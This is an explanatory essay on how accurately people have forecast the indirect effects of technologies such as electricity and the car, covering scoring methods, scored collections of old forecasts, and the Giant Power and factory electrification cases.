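# How well anyone has forecast the indirect effects of general-purpose technologies

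## What indirect effects are and how a forecast of them is scored

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three features in 1995, with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor among their examples. Electricity has all three. Factories, homes and railways adopted it, generators and motors kept getting cheaper and better for decades, and other people invented things that used it, such as the radio and the domestic refrigerator, that were not part of the original business of selling light.

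An inventor can usually say what a machine will do for its buyer, but it is much harder to predict what buyers, their employers and their governments will do differently afterwards. Those later changes include much of what people now associate with electricity, the car or the internet. Governments and firms want forecasts of them because roads, schools and laws take years to change. How good such forecasts have been depends partly on what counts as an effect and partly on how the forecasts are scored.

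### Orders of effect

A technology's first-order effect is what it does directly for its users. Its indirect effects are the second-order effects and everything after them. The car is the usual example. Its first-order effect is faster travel, which lets households live further from work without spending longer on the road. Some households then move out and builders put up suburbs for them, which is a second-order effect. Retailers can then do well on cheap land outside the city, because their customers own cars and live at its edge. These out-of-town shops are a third-order effect.

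The last link depends on more than cars. Evans, in *Cars and second order consequences*, an essay on electric and self-driving vehicles, describes large out-of-town stores as a bet on land costs, transport costs and people's willingness to drive and park. If one of those changes, the stores may not be built, however many people drive. An effect can also act on its cause. The textbook chapter *Transportation, Accessibility, and the Built Environment* describes a feedback loop in which shorter journeys push growth to the city's edge and the new layout then changes how people travel. A family in a suburb with no shop within walking distance needs a car, so suburbs that grew because of cars also lead more people to own them.

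Even in a straight chain, an effect's number depends on where the analyst starts counting. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes a method for estimating how digital technology changes greenhouse gas emissions. Bergmark (2023) explains in *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480* that first-order effects come from the equipment's physical existence, second-order effects from its use, and higher-order effects from changes in consumption, lifestyles and values. By this count, smoke from the car factory is a first-order effect of the car, faster travel is a second-order effect, and the suburbs move up to the higher orders. Orange's *Recommendation L.1480 quantifies all usage-related CO2 impacts including the rebound effect* applies the method to remote working, where less commuting is a second-order effect and working from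 a second home is a higher-order one.

In a 2014 paper quoted in Simmons's *Second order consequences*, Börjesson Rivera and colleagues chose not to separate second-order from third-order effects because they thought the line often depended on the academic background of whoever drew it. They counted substitution, such as sending an e-mail instead of a letter, as first-order because it was part of what the product was for.

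Simmons suggests counting decisions. An effect moves up one order each time the chain passes through the choice of somebody pursuing their own goals. Falling dominoes are a chain of effects too, but the last fall surprises nobody because dominoes make no choices. The household chooses to move out and then the retailer chooses to build, so suburbs are still a second-order effect and shops a third-order one. The rule comes from a note on a personal website and is not a standard, but it identifies why indirect effects are hard to forecast. A forecaster has to guess what people with other aims will do in circumstances that do not exist yet. The rule also works better than the definition in the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), which describes second-order effects as unintended consequences that often matter more to society than the first-order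 ones. That definition fits less well because a retailer who builds beyond the ring road intends to do so, and many indirect effects are small.

A cascade story strings such links into a single sequence. Evans gives an example in which electric cars need no petrol, so petrol stations close. Well over half of American tobacco sales take place at petrol stations, and many smokers buy on impulse, so some of them might smoke less. Tobacco kills about 500,000 Americans a year and car crashes about 35,000, so on this account switching to electric cars could affect health more through smoking than through anything that happens on the road. Evans presents this only as a possibility and acknowledges that other shops would pick up some of the tobacco sales.

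### Four ways to be wrong

The first kind of failure is omission, where no forecast in the set mentioned an important effect. Evans repeats a saying that mass car ownership was easy to predict and Wal-Mart was hard. H. G. Wells forecast the spread of suburbs, so someone may foresee the early effects in a chain even when nobody foresees the later ones. The saying is not evidence of an omission. To establish one, someone has to search the old forecasts, and finding nothing proves only that the effect was missing from the forecasts searched.

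A forecaster can also name the right effect and get its direction wrong. Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, recalls that both supporters and opponents of the railway expected it to make horses obsolete. But the number of horses grew, and in Britain it did not peak until 1905. Trains made long journeys cheap, so people sent more goods, and horses had to carry those goods to the station. Railway companies also used horses to move wagons around their yards. Odlyzko sees the same mistake in the recurring promise that better communications will reduce travel, when by his reckoning the two have grown together for about two centuries. In both cases the forecasters expected one thing to replace another and overlooked how much the total would grow. Evans does not commit himself on whether self-driving cars will increase or reduce congestion, because they should let a road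 carry more traffic, but easier driving also encourages people to make more trips.

Forecasters often overestimate or underestimate how large a change will be. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) compared five decades of American forecasts with what happened. It found that the factory integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of expectations, while the internet was adopted much faster than expected in the 1990s. The National Research Council attributes early underestimates of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet to a failure to imagine falling prices combining with network effects, where each new user makes a network more valuable to the others. These are errors about adoption rather than indirect effects, but they lead to errors about indirect effects too, since a forecaster who underestimates how many people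 will own cars will also underestimate the growth of suburbs.

As an example of a wrong date, suppose someone in the 1830s had forecast that machines would replace the horse, without saying which machines. The forecast would have come true, but only after 1905, and a stable owner who sold the business in 1840 because of it would have missed more than sixty years of trade. Whether this counts as a wrong date or a wrong direction depends on how long the judge is willing to wait.

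### Scoring scales

The simplest way to score old forecasts is to ask a panel. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright did this for 100 technology forecasts in a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Eight experts, working independently, gave each forecast one of five marks:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true.
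2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in, what were they thinking?

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser points out that it is technically improper to average marks that give only an order, though he doubts it changed the overall picture much. The cut-off is stricter than it looks, because a forecast fails if seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", which gives an average of 17/8, or 2.125. If one of the seven is impressed enough to say "Bingo" instead, the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes. The scale therefore mixes up whether a thing happened with how clever it was to predict it.

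A later exercise scored correctness and difficulty separately. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky reports on work by the research group Arb, which scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Each prediction got a mark for correctness from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), with 1 for near misses and unclear cases, and a mark for difficulty from 1 (common knowledge at the time) to 5 (no existing trend pointed that way). Difficulty matters because a writer can be right often by predicting only what everyone already expects. Muehlhauser regrets that nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same 100 items as Kahn and Wiener, because without such a poll it is hard to know which of their forecasts were surprising. A difficulty mark is at best a partial substitute, because the people who assign it already know how things turned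 out, and what has happened tends to look obvious.

Where forecasters state probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. For each question one takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and then averages over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Here is an invented forecaster with three questions about the car:

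| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will suburbs grow faster than city centres? | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will most cities ban private cars? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will road deaths fall as drivers gain practice? | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.94, so their average over the three questions is about 0.31. Answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25. The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but still got a worse score than that, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

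The Brier score is of little use for most old predictions, which came without probabilities. It also covers only the effects that somebody thought to ask about, so a group of forecasters can score very well and still miss the most important indirect effect.

### Why effects are harder to score than inventions

The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers the invention of a device, its timing, its characteristics and performance, and how fast it spreads. A judge can check all of these against the device and its sales figures. The definition leaves out the device's effects on society, which are much harder to check. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of judging effects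 rather than from worse foresight.

Forecasts of indirect effects are hard to score mainly because a judge must show what caused the effect. A judge can score a forecast of satellite television by checking whether homes receive it, but scoring a forecast that the car would produce suburbs also requires showing that the car did produce them. The textbook chapter *Transportation and New Technologies* recounts that electric streetcars were already letting workers live on the edge of American cities and commute to the centre in the late 1800s. The judge therefore has to subtract the suburbs that streetcars would have produced anyway, but nobody has observed how the same cities would have grown without cars.

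Careful researchers can reach very different estimates of digital technology's indirect environmental effects. Bieser and Hilty (2018), in *Assessing Indirect Environmental Effects of Information and Communication Technology (ICT)*, found 54 studies using 15 approaches. An industry association's study estimated that digital applications could avoid up to 20% of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions in 2030. An earlier model for the European Commission suggested that the good and bad effects would roughly cancel out by 2020. The target years differ, but Bieser and Hilty attribute the disagreement to method, because the industry study used a simple static calculation while the Commission's model simulated how society and the economy change over time.

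Such a dispute can't be settled by waiting for the target year. The world's emissions in 2020 are on record, but nobody can observe what they would have been without digital technology. The same problem applies to a single product. One study in the review found that making an e-book reader causes about as much greenhouse gas as producing 30 to 40 average books, so whether the device reduces emissions depends on how many paper books its owner would otherwise have bought.

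Vague wording makes forecasts even harder to score. Albright's judges agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers. They agreed least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which an aerobics video might satisfy. Forecasts of social effects tend to be vague because there is no device to specify. Evans admits that he cannot say what will happen to car repairs, commercial property or buses, only that something will, and probably something big. That prediction is reasonable, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

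A success rate also depends on which forecasts are scored. People remember the brilliant ones and the ridiculous ones. Odlyzko, like many writers on the subject, cites Ken Olsen, a leading figure in the development of minicomputers, who doubted that anyone needed a computer at home. Such stories can't give a success rate, because nobody has counted the dull predictions made alongside them. Scorers can avoid this problem by choosing the whole set of forecasts before scoring any of them. Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find. It offered critics $5 for each spreadsheet cell they persuaded it to change. Using three writers who are still remembered could still bias the result, though Karnofsky replies that they are famous for their fiction, which Arb left out.

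Even a complete collection of predictions cannot show which effects nobody predicted, because it contains only what people wrote down. Finding those effects requires listing the effects that occurred and looking back for anyone who foresaw them. This introduces another bias, because whoever draws up the list will choose effects that seem important today.

Finally, a warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a planner warns in 1960 that out-of-town shops will empty the high street. The local council refuses permission for the shops, the high street survives, and a panel forty years later marks the forecast "Oops". The National Research Council instead counts a forecast as successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. That test is more sensible from the local council's point of view, but it brings back the problem of attribution, because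 the judge has to know what would have happened without the warning. The "millennium bug" raised the same difficulty. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored the year as two digits, few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how many the repairs prevented. A forecaster can protect a warning by adding "if nobody acts", but if somebody does act, the warning can no longer be checked against what happened.

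## Collections of old forecasts, scored against what happened

Most of the old forecasts that anyone has scored are about machines, and far fewer are about their effects on society. Wise's study is the most relevant to indirect effects because he compared both kinds of forecast.

### Machines and their effects

Wise checked predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 against what had happened by the time he published in 1976. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, says the sample contained 1,556 published predictions, on social, economic and political changes as well as technical ones. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. The test was generous, because a prediction from 1890 had had 86 years to come true and Wise also gave credit for those still on the way. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change.

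The gap Wise found between predictions of effects and predictions of technical change was statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But in a sample this large, even a small gap would be significant. If half the predictions had been about effects, a difference of about five percentage points would have been enough. Wise's result is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than that it is wide.

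Arb's scores for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein give a rough idea of how wide it might be. Arb labelled each prediction as being about what technology could do, technology and the economy, or technology and culture, and dropped any unrelated to technology. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* gives totals for all the predictions and for those about what technology could do. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the predictions about the economy and culture. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out near misses and unclear cases.

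| Writer | Correct on technology | Correct on the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture, with a combined gap of about 16 points. Clarke made 277 of the 389 predictions, so the bottom row mostly reflects his results. His own gap is 11 points.

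These scores give little support to the idea that effects look harder to predict only because they are harder to judge. Arb's scorers put 13% of the predictions about the economy and culture in the middle category of near misses and unclear cases, compared with 17% of those about technology. Counting the whole middle category as correct hardly changes the gap (59% for technology, 44% for the economy and culture). Timing is a more serious problem, because most of the predictions had no date, and Arb generally gave those the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Effects come after the inventions that cause them, so some of the effects that Arb marked wrong may only be late.

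Some forecasts are also hard to assign to one of the two columns. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth, and that perhaps within fifty years people could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali as well as they could from London. Arb marked this correct and at first filed it under technology, although the second half is about how people would work. Karnofsky assumes Clarke meant that people could make business calls from Bali, not that they could work there without losing productivity. If Clarke did mean the latter, he was predicting remote work, a much bigger claim than good telephone service and one that people still argue about.

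### Where steady trends helped

Success also varied widely by field of technology. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that his panel judged about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts for the year 2000 successful. He sorted the forecasts into nine fields. The success rate was about 80% in computers and communication, but no higher than about 50% in any other field, including aerospace, materials, health and lifestyle. If each field had contained the same number of forecasts, the other eight would have averaged about 41%.

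Muehlhauser lists the best and worst items, and they fit this pattern. The judges gave their highest marks to cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. The bottom four were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

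Albright's explanation is that computing and communications were already getting more capable and cheaper in 1967, and that anyone who looked could see the trend. If the price of a calculation halves every two years, it falls to about a thousandth of its original level in twenty years. A forecaster can then estimate when a small shop will be able to afford a computer that is far too expensive today, without knowing who will build it or how. There was no similar trend for forecasting hibernation. Albright adds that falling costs help sustain the trend, because cheaper equipment lets more people experiment and some of them find the next improvement.

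A steady trend also makes vague forecasts come true. Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, includes a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" by some date between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached those numbers in different decades. If a technology keeps growing, it eventually satisfies every reading, and a judge looking back much later can score the forecast generously without noticing. This may account for some of the 80% for computing.

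Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, also found an advantage for trends. Her team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments, industry bodies and research institutes, and could check 435 of them. The team counted a forecast as a success if the event arrived within 30% of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. Among the 423 forecasts left after the team removed outliers, those based on trend analysis, whether or not it used numbers, were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Kahn and Wiener's book was one of the 16 documents, so this is not a fully independent confirmation of Albright. The comparison may also favour trends because people tend to extend trends in things that are already measured, such as population, which may be easier to predict anyway.

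It is unclear how far this helps with indirect effects, because Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list consists mostly of inventions. Among the top four items, "pervasive business use of computers" comes nearest to a social effect, but it forecasts only adoption, not consequences such as what would happen to typing pools.

Mullins found that forecasts of the economy were the least accurate of the six subjects she covered, though many economic forecasts, such as the growth rate of world output, aren't tied to a particular technology. Her rules also excluded causal forecasts, and a forecast of an indirect effect is causal almost by definition. Only eight of the 769 forecasts were excluded for being causal or for using words such as "perhaps", so either the documents contained very few explicit causal claims or the analysts had passed over them at an earlier stage.

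Trends in social behaviour are less dependable than trends in cost. *What we got wrong*, published by the European Union Institute for Security Studies, cites a 1983 article on the future of marriage. The article observed that married American women aged 25 to 44 had been taking jobs so quickly since 1960 that their employment rate would match married men's, at 97.1%, in fifteen years, but it did not. A chip maker has a reason to keep cutting costs because each further cut wins more customers. A household in which both partners already work cannot make that change again, and the households that have not yet made it probably have the strongest reasons not to.

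Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who extends exponential trends unusually far, shows the same weakness outside computing. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that human lifespan was increasing by almost half a year every year, and he expected it to increase by more than a year every year within a decade. World life expectancy was then rising by about 0.3 years a year, and much of the rise came from reductions in early death that richer countries had already achieved. Karnofsky cites two projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Among the predictions for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

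### Expertise, confidence and difficulty

Wise found that accuracy in forecasting a technology's consequences was, in his sample, at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Armstrong, describing the same study, says instead that people with experience in the relevant field had a slight advantage. In either account, the advantage is too small to be much use in choosing whom to believe.

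Armstrong goes further and argues that, beyond a minimum that is quick to acquire, expertise adds almost nothing to forecasts of change, so people who buy forecasts should hire the cheapest expert. Most of his evidence comes from finance and psychology, and share prices are a special case because they already reflect what experts know. Apart from Wise, his evidence closest to technology is a 1950 study in which Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick had 26 experts forecast 123 events in the social and natural sciences. The forecasters with more expertise did only slightly better. Expertise in a technology probably helps little with forecasting its indirect effects, because an engine designer, for example, knows no more than other people about why families move house.

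Kahn and Wiener were professional futurists, and their main failing was overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. This statement is ambiguous, and elsewhere in the book they deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes it literally because of a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If they considered everything on the second list less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each item on the first a probability above 83%.

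On that reading they did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. If they had put 90% on each of the 100 items and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Answering 50% throughout would have earned a better score of 0.25. Karnofsky is less critical, noting that people often get 40–50% of their interesting long-range predictions right, though some make their record look worse by sounding certain. A planner could still use forecasts with that success rate if they ignored how certain the forecasters sounded.

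Karnofsky rates Asimov highest of the three science-fiction writers and Heinlein lowest, and they differ almost entirely on the hard predictions. On predictions with a difficulty mark of 3 or less, Asimov and Heinlein were each right 42% of the time and Clarke 45%. On those marked 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did better on the hard predictions than on the easy ones. The samples are small, but the difficulty scale may also be at fault, because its description of a 5 begins with the word "prescient", which few people would apply to a prediction that had turned out false.

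Karnofsky's reading of the predictions is the main evidence of what the better forecasters did differently. He describes Asimov's as detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people in 2014 would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read passages from books, and that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein alternated between extravagant claims about space travel and safe predictions that something would not happen, such as time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions was bound to be correct.

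Karnofsky has a stake in the result. He argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he commissioned the scoring in reply to people who dismiss long-range forecasts. He chose the writers by looking up who counted as the "Big Three" of science fiction, which kept him from choosing writers because their predictions had come true. He judged their record "fine" from reading the predictions, since he had no benchmark to compare them with.

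These collections cannot establish that a forecasting method caused the accuracy associated with it, as Muehlhauser points out in his 2019 article. Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so those who extended trends may also have picked easier subjects. He adds that most long-range forecasters had little reason to care about being right. As far as he could tell, the organisers and funders of even the best-known exercises never checked the results.

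### Wells's unusually high score

H. G. Wells seems to have done far better than any of these people. His 1901 book, *Anticipations of the Reaction of Mechanical and Scientific Progress upon Human Life and Thought*, is about effects, so it should have been harder to get right than a list of inventions. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, scored its dozens of predictions for the magazine *The Futurist* in 2007. He found about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*.

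Crabtree counted partial successes and Arb did not, but that explains little of the difference, because Wells scores well above the three science-fiction writers under either rule. Arb's rule leaves the middle category out of the calculation, which would give Wells 60 right for every 20 wrong, or 75%. Crabtree's rule would raise the three writers from 44% to 52%, and even that overstates their success, because Arb's middle category includes unclear cases as well as near misses.

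Lenient judging probably explains more. Wells expected about 20 million people in London by 2000 and 40 million in greater New York. The actual figures were a little over 8 million and 19 million. Crabtree still counted the growth of cities and suburbs as a success, reasoning that an error of that size is not bad over a century. He also counted Wells's forecast of four social classes as a success, though he conceded that the classes are less distinct than Wells expected. A stricter judge could have failed both forecasts. Albright's eight judges differed greatly in how many of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts they thought had happened, whereas Crabtree judged Wells's alone. The word "remarkable" in the title of his article also suggests that he admired the forecasts.

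He also had to decide what counted as one prediction. Kahn and Wiener numbered theirs, but Wells's book and the story of AI's near future that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021 are continuous narratives, so a scorer must choose where one prediction ends and the next begins. If Wells was right about suburbs, a scorer could count that once, or could count the offices that moved there and the shopping districts left behind as separate successes. Counting successes separately while grouping failures together would raise the success rate. Wells also often put his ideas as proposals or suppositions, and a scorer could easily justify leaving out the ones that failed.

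Crabtree's assessment may also suffer from selection bias. Karnofsky's defence of his own choice partly applies to Wells, who, like Asimov, was famous for his novels. But Crabtree picked a book that already had a reputation for foresight, whereas Arb searched widely through its three writers' nonfiction. Other people also wrote about the coming century in 1901, and those who got it wrong have had fewer admirers who might score their forecasts.

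Wells's method may still have helped. His chapters begin with locomotion, move on to the spread of cities that faster travel would allow, and then take up social classes, the family, democracy, war, language and world government, often building on earlier ones. If he succeeded because he worked forward from transport, his early chapters should be the most accurate, and to some extent they are. His correct forecasts of internal combustion replacing steam and of suburbs growing are in the first two chapters, while his incorrect forecasts of the end of parliamentary democracy and of a world state run by a technical elite are in the fifth and ninth.

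The pattern has exceptions. In later chapters, Wells correctly predicted the spread of English and wars that would draw in whole economies. In the first chapter, he mentioned flying machines only in a footnote and doubted that they would change transport much. He did not expect anyone to perfect them until about 1950, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. World government is also harder to predict than suburbs by any method. The method looks most useful for predicting effects one or two steps removed from a change in cost or speed, but even there the evidence comes from one writer's predictions, scored by one judge. A fairer test would mix Wells's predictions with Asimov's and Clarke's, remove the names as far as possible, and have the same panel score them all.

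### What a hit rate leaves out

Crabtree noticed two large gaps in Wells's book. Wells seems never to have considered that women might go out to work in numbers nearly equal to men's, and he did not foresee that any faith other than a version of Protestantism might matter much in the new century. Neither gap lowers the 80% hit rate, which covers only the predictions Wells made.

Scorers have a good reason to leave out changes that a forecaster never mentioned: if these counted as failures, a critic could lower the score almost at will by listing more of them. If 40 of a writer's 50 predictions come true, the success rate is 80%. Counting ten important changes the writer missed lowers it to 67%, and counting twenty lowers it to 57%. But leaving omissions out also means that Wise's "fewer than half", Albright's 45% and Crabtree's 80% measure how reliable the forecasts were and do not measure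 how much of the future they covered. A planner who wants to avoid surprises needs to know about coverage at least as much as reliability.

Doing better on one measure can mean doing worse on the other. A writer can raise the hit rate by making only safe predictions, such as Heinlein's about time travel. Someone who speculates about every consequence of a new machine will be wrong more often but leave fewer gaps, and none of the scoring rules gives credit for the wider coverage.

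Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* describes a 1960s film about the office of the future that got much of the equipment right, including something like the fax machine, but showed no women in the office. A scorer who checked only the machines would have given the film high marks and missed that omission.

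## Electricity and the automobile: what contemporaries expected and what followed

Electricity and the car are useful cases because several people who expected them to transform society wrote out their reasoning. Checking each step of that reasoning can show why a forecast went wrong, which a hit rate does not.

### Giant power and the return to small towns

In 1925 Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, told the state's General Assembly that electricity would change society even more than steam had. As Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* recounts, he credited steam with a huge rise in production but blamed it for crowded cities, decaying small communities and weaker family ties. He expected electricity to reverse the trend towards concentrated industry, mass factory labour and slums. Many reformers of the 1920s agreed with him, and their argument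 comes down to four steps:

1. Steam power was cheap only in large amounts and close to the engine, so manufacturers built big factories and workers crowded around them.
2. Wires could carry power almost anywhere.
3. Manufacturers would therefore spread out.
4. Workers would follow, so the cities would thin out and small towns would revive.

The first step was sound. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that small steam engines used much more energy than large ones for the same work, so it was cheaper to run many machines from one engine. Rotating shafts and belts carried the power to the machines, and turning the shafts alone could use a third to three-quarters of it. The second step was also right, since engineers knew by the early 1890s that electricity could bring a factory power from a distant waterfall or coal depot.

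Most of the forecasters took the third step for granted. Joseph Hart, a professor and magazine editor, called steam the "great centralizer" and thought electricity would let people return to a more natural life in small communities. In the early 1930s the historian Lewis Mumford thought that, since each machine could now have its own motor, small parts for lawn mowers might be made in farmhouses instead of the crowded homes of Philadelphia. In Britain, The Spectator (1930) expected electrification schemes like the one around Bedford to "help to take industry back to the land".

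Henry Ford tried it by converting old mills on small rivers near Detroit into water-powered factories that made parts for his cars. By 1924 he had 17 men making screws and carburettor parts in one village, 25 mechanics in a second, 150 women making generator parts in a third and 350 men making valves in a fourth. He let the workers off at planting and harvest so they could farm. Ford said his costs were lower there than at his main plant, but Invention & Technology judges that the village factories would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects. Manufacturers had little reason to copy him unless they shared his other motives, which included nostalgia for his boyhood on a farm and a belief that small workforces caused less trouble.

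Few did, and the third step failed. Wires could carry power into a city as easily as out of it. Lifts and electric lighting made tall buildings practical, electric railways brought in more workers, and long power lines connected remote dams to growing cities. Invention & Technology attributes this to people with money and influence already tied up in cities and large factories, who adapted electricity to their own purposes. A simpler explanation is that manufacturers had crowded together to be near workers, suppliers, customers and railways as well as an engine, and electricity removed only the need for the engine to be close.

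The motor helped large factories as well as small ones. Devine notes that, as electric drive spread, the technical press began to describe very large factory buildings. He conjectures that the risk of fire and of a single breakdown stopping everything had previously limited their size. Power companies also sold electricity to small firms that had until then rented a share of somebody else's shaft. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that small motors allowed small-scale industry in Japan to mechanise. The forecasters were therefore right that electricity would help small producers, but wrong to assume that those producers would be in the country.

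Pinchot could have replied that nobody had tried his plan. He had told the Assembly that the benefits depended on political action, because a private monopoly might otherwise take control of the power supply. His "Giant Power" scheme called for huge power stations beside the coal mines of western Pennsylvania, with lines to the industrial east and branches to small towns and farms on the way. The state legislature blocked it (Sholdice, 2014, *It is the finest piece of government work that I know of*). In his *First Message to the General Assembly of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (1931), Pinchot recalled that in 1925 the public had known little, and cared less, about what the power companies charged.

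Pinchot's advisers had a working example in Ontario, which weakens this defence. The province had run a public power utility since 1906. It sold electricity at cost and served rural districts, and Sholdice shows that the Giant Power staff depended on it for technical data. Toronto and Hamilton nevertheless kept growing as industrial cities. Ontario is only a rough test of the Pennsylvania plan, but it suggests that cheap public power wasn't enough to disperse industry.

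Pinchot did much better on electricity's direct uses. He said it would enter daily life from morning to night, and farmers would use it for milking, cutting feed and sawing wood. Farmers had to wait, because private companies made little money from rural lines. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten was connected. Morris Cooke, who had directed the Giant Power survey, then became head of the federal Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to build the lines, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten were connected. Many factories did eventually leave crowded city centres, mostly after the Second World War, when lorries and motorways made it practical to build on cheap land at the edge of the city. Most of them moved to suburbs, and many farming districts went on losing people.

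### The motor inside the factory

Engineers who studied electricity's effects inside the factory made better forecasts. The economic historian Paul David made this story famous in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*, and Devine's earlier article supplies much of the detail.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped throughout a room or sometimes the whole factory.

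Electricity changed how factories drove their machines in three stages. In the 1880s and early 1890s, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. During the 1890s, some of them adopted group drive, dividing the machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last stage was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Unit drive became the most common method only in the 1920s. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

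Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so the direct saving was less than 1% of the total cost. The indirect gains were much bigger. Without shafts overhead, a manager could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials travelled less far. Cranes could move freely under the ceiling, daylight could come in through the roof, and one broken motor stopped only one machine. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. His figures summarised manufacturers' own estimates and probably included few disappointed customers, but even a gain a tenth as large would have been worth more than the coal saved.

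Some engineers expected this. At a professional meeting in 1895, one speaker predicted that clear headroom and small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials, and nine years later an engineer called such cranes an "inestimable boon". The superintendent of a locomotive works said in 1901 that he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors.

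The engineers were right about the effect, but it took about twenty years to arrive, not "soon" as they had predicted. Their task was also much easier than Pinchot's, because they were predicting a change one causal step from the motor, in a kind of building they knew well, and some factories had already made the change. Even so, most engineers in the 1890s advised against separate motors for any but the largest machines, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

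David and Wright explain the delay mainly by the cost of replacing factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts had little to gain from tearing it down, so the full benefit came only with new buildings. The price of electricity from power companies also didn't fall substantially until after about 1914. Devine adds that toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor. In the 1920s, when firms were investing heavily, they could build light single-storey factories laid out for unit drive from the start.

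Manufacturing productivity, measured as output per unit of labour and capital combined, then grew by 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929, up from 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. This is what one would expect if a general-purpose technology was responsible, since unrelated inventions would probably have helped some industries and missed others.

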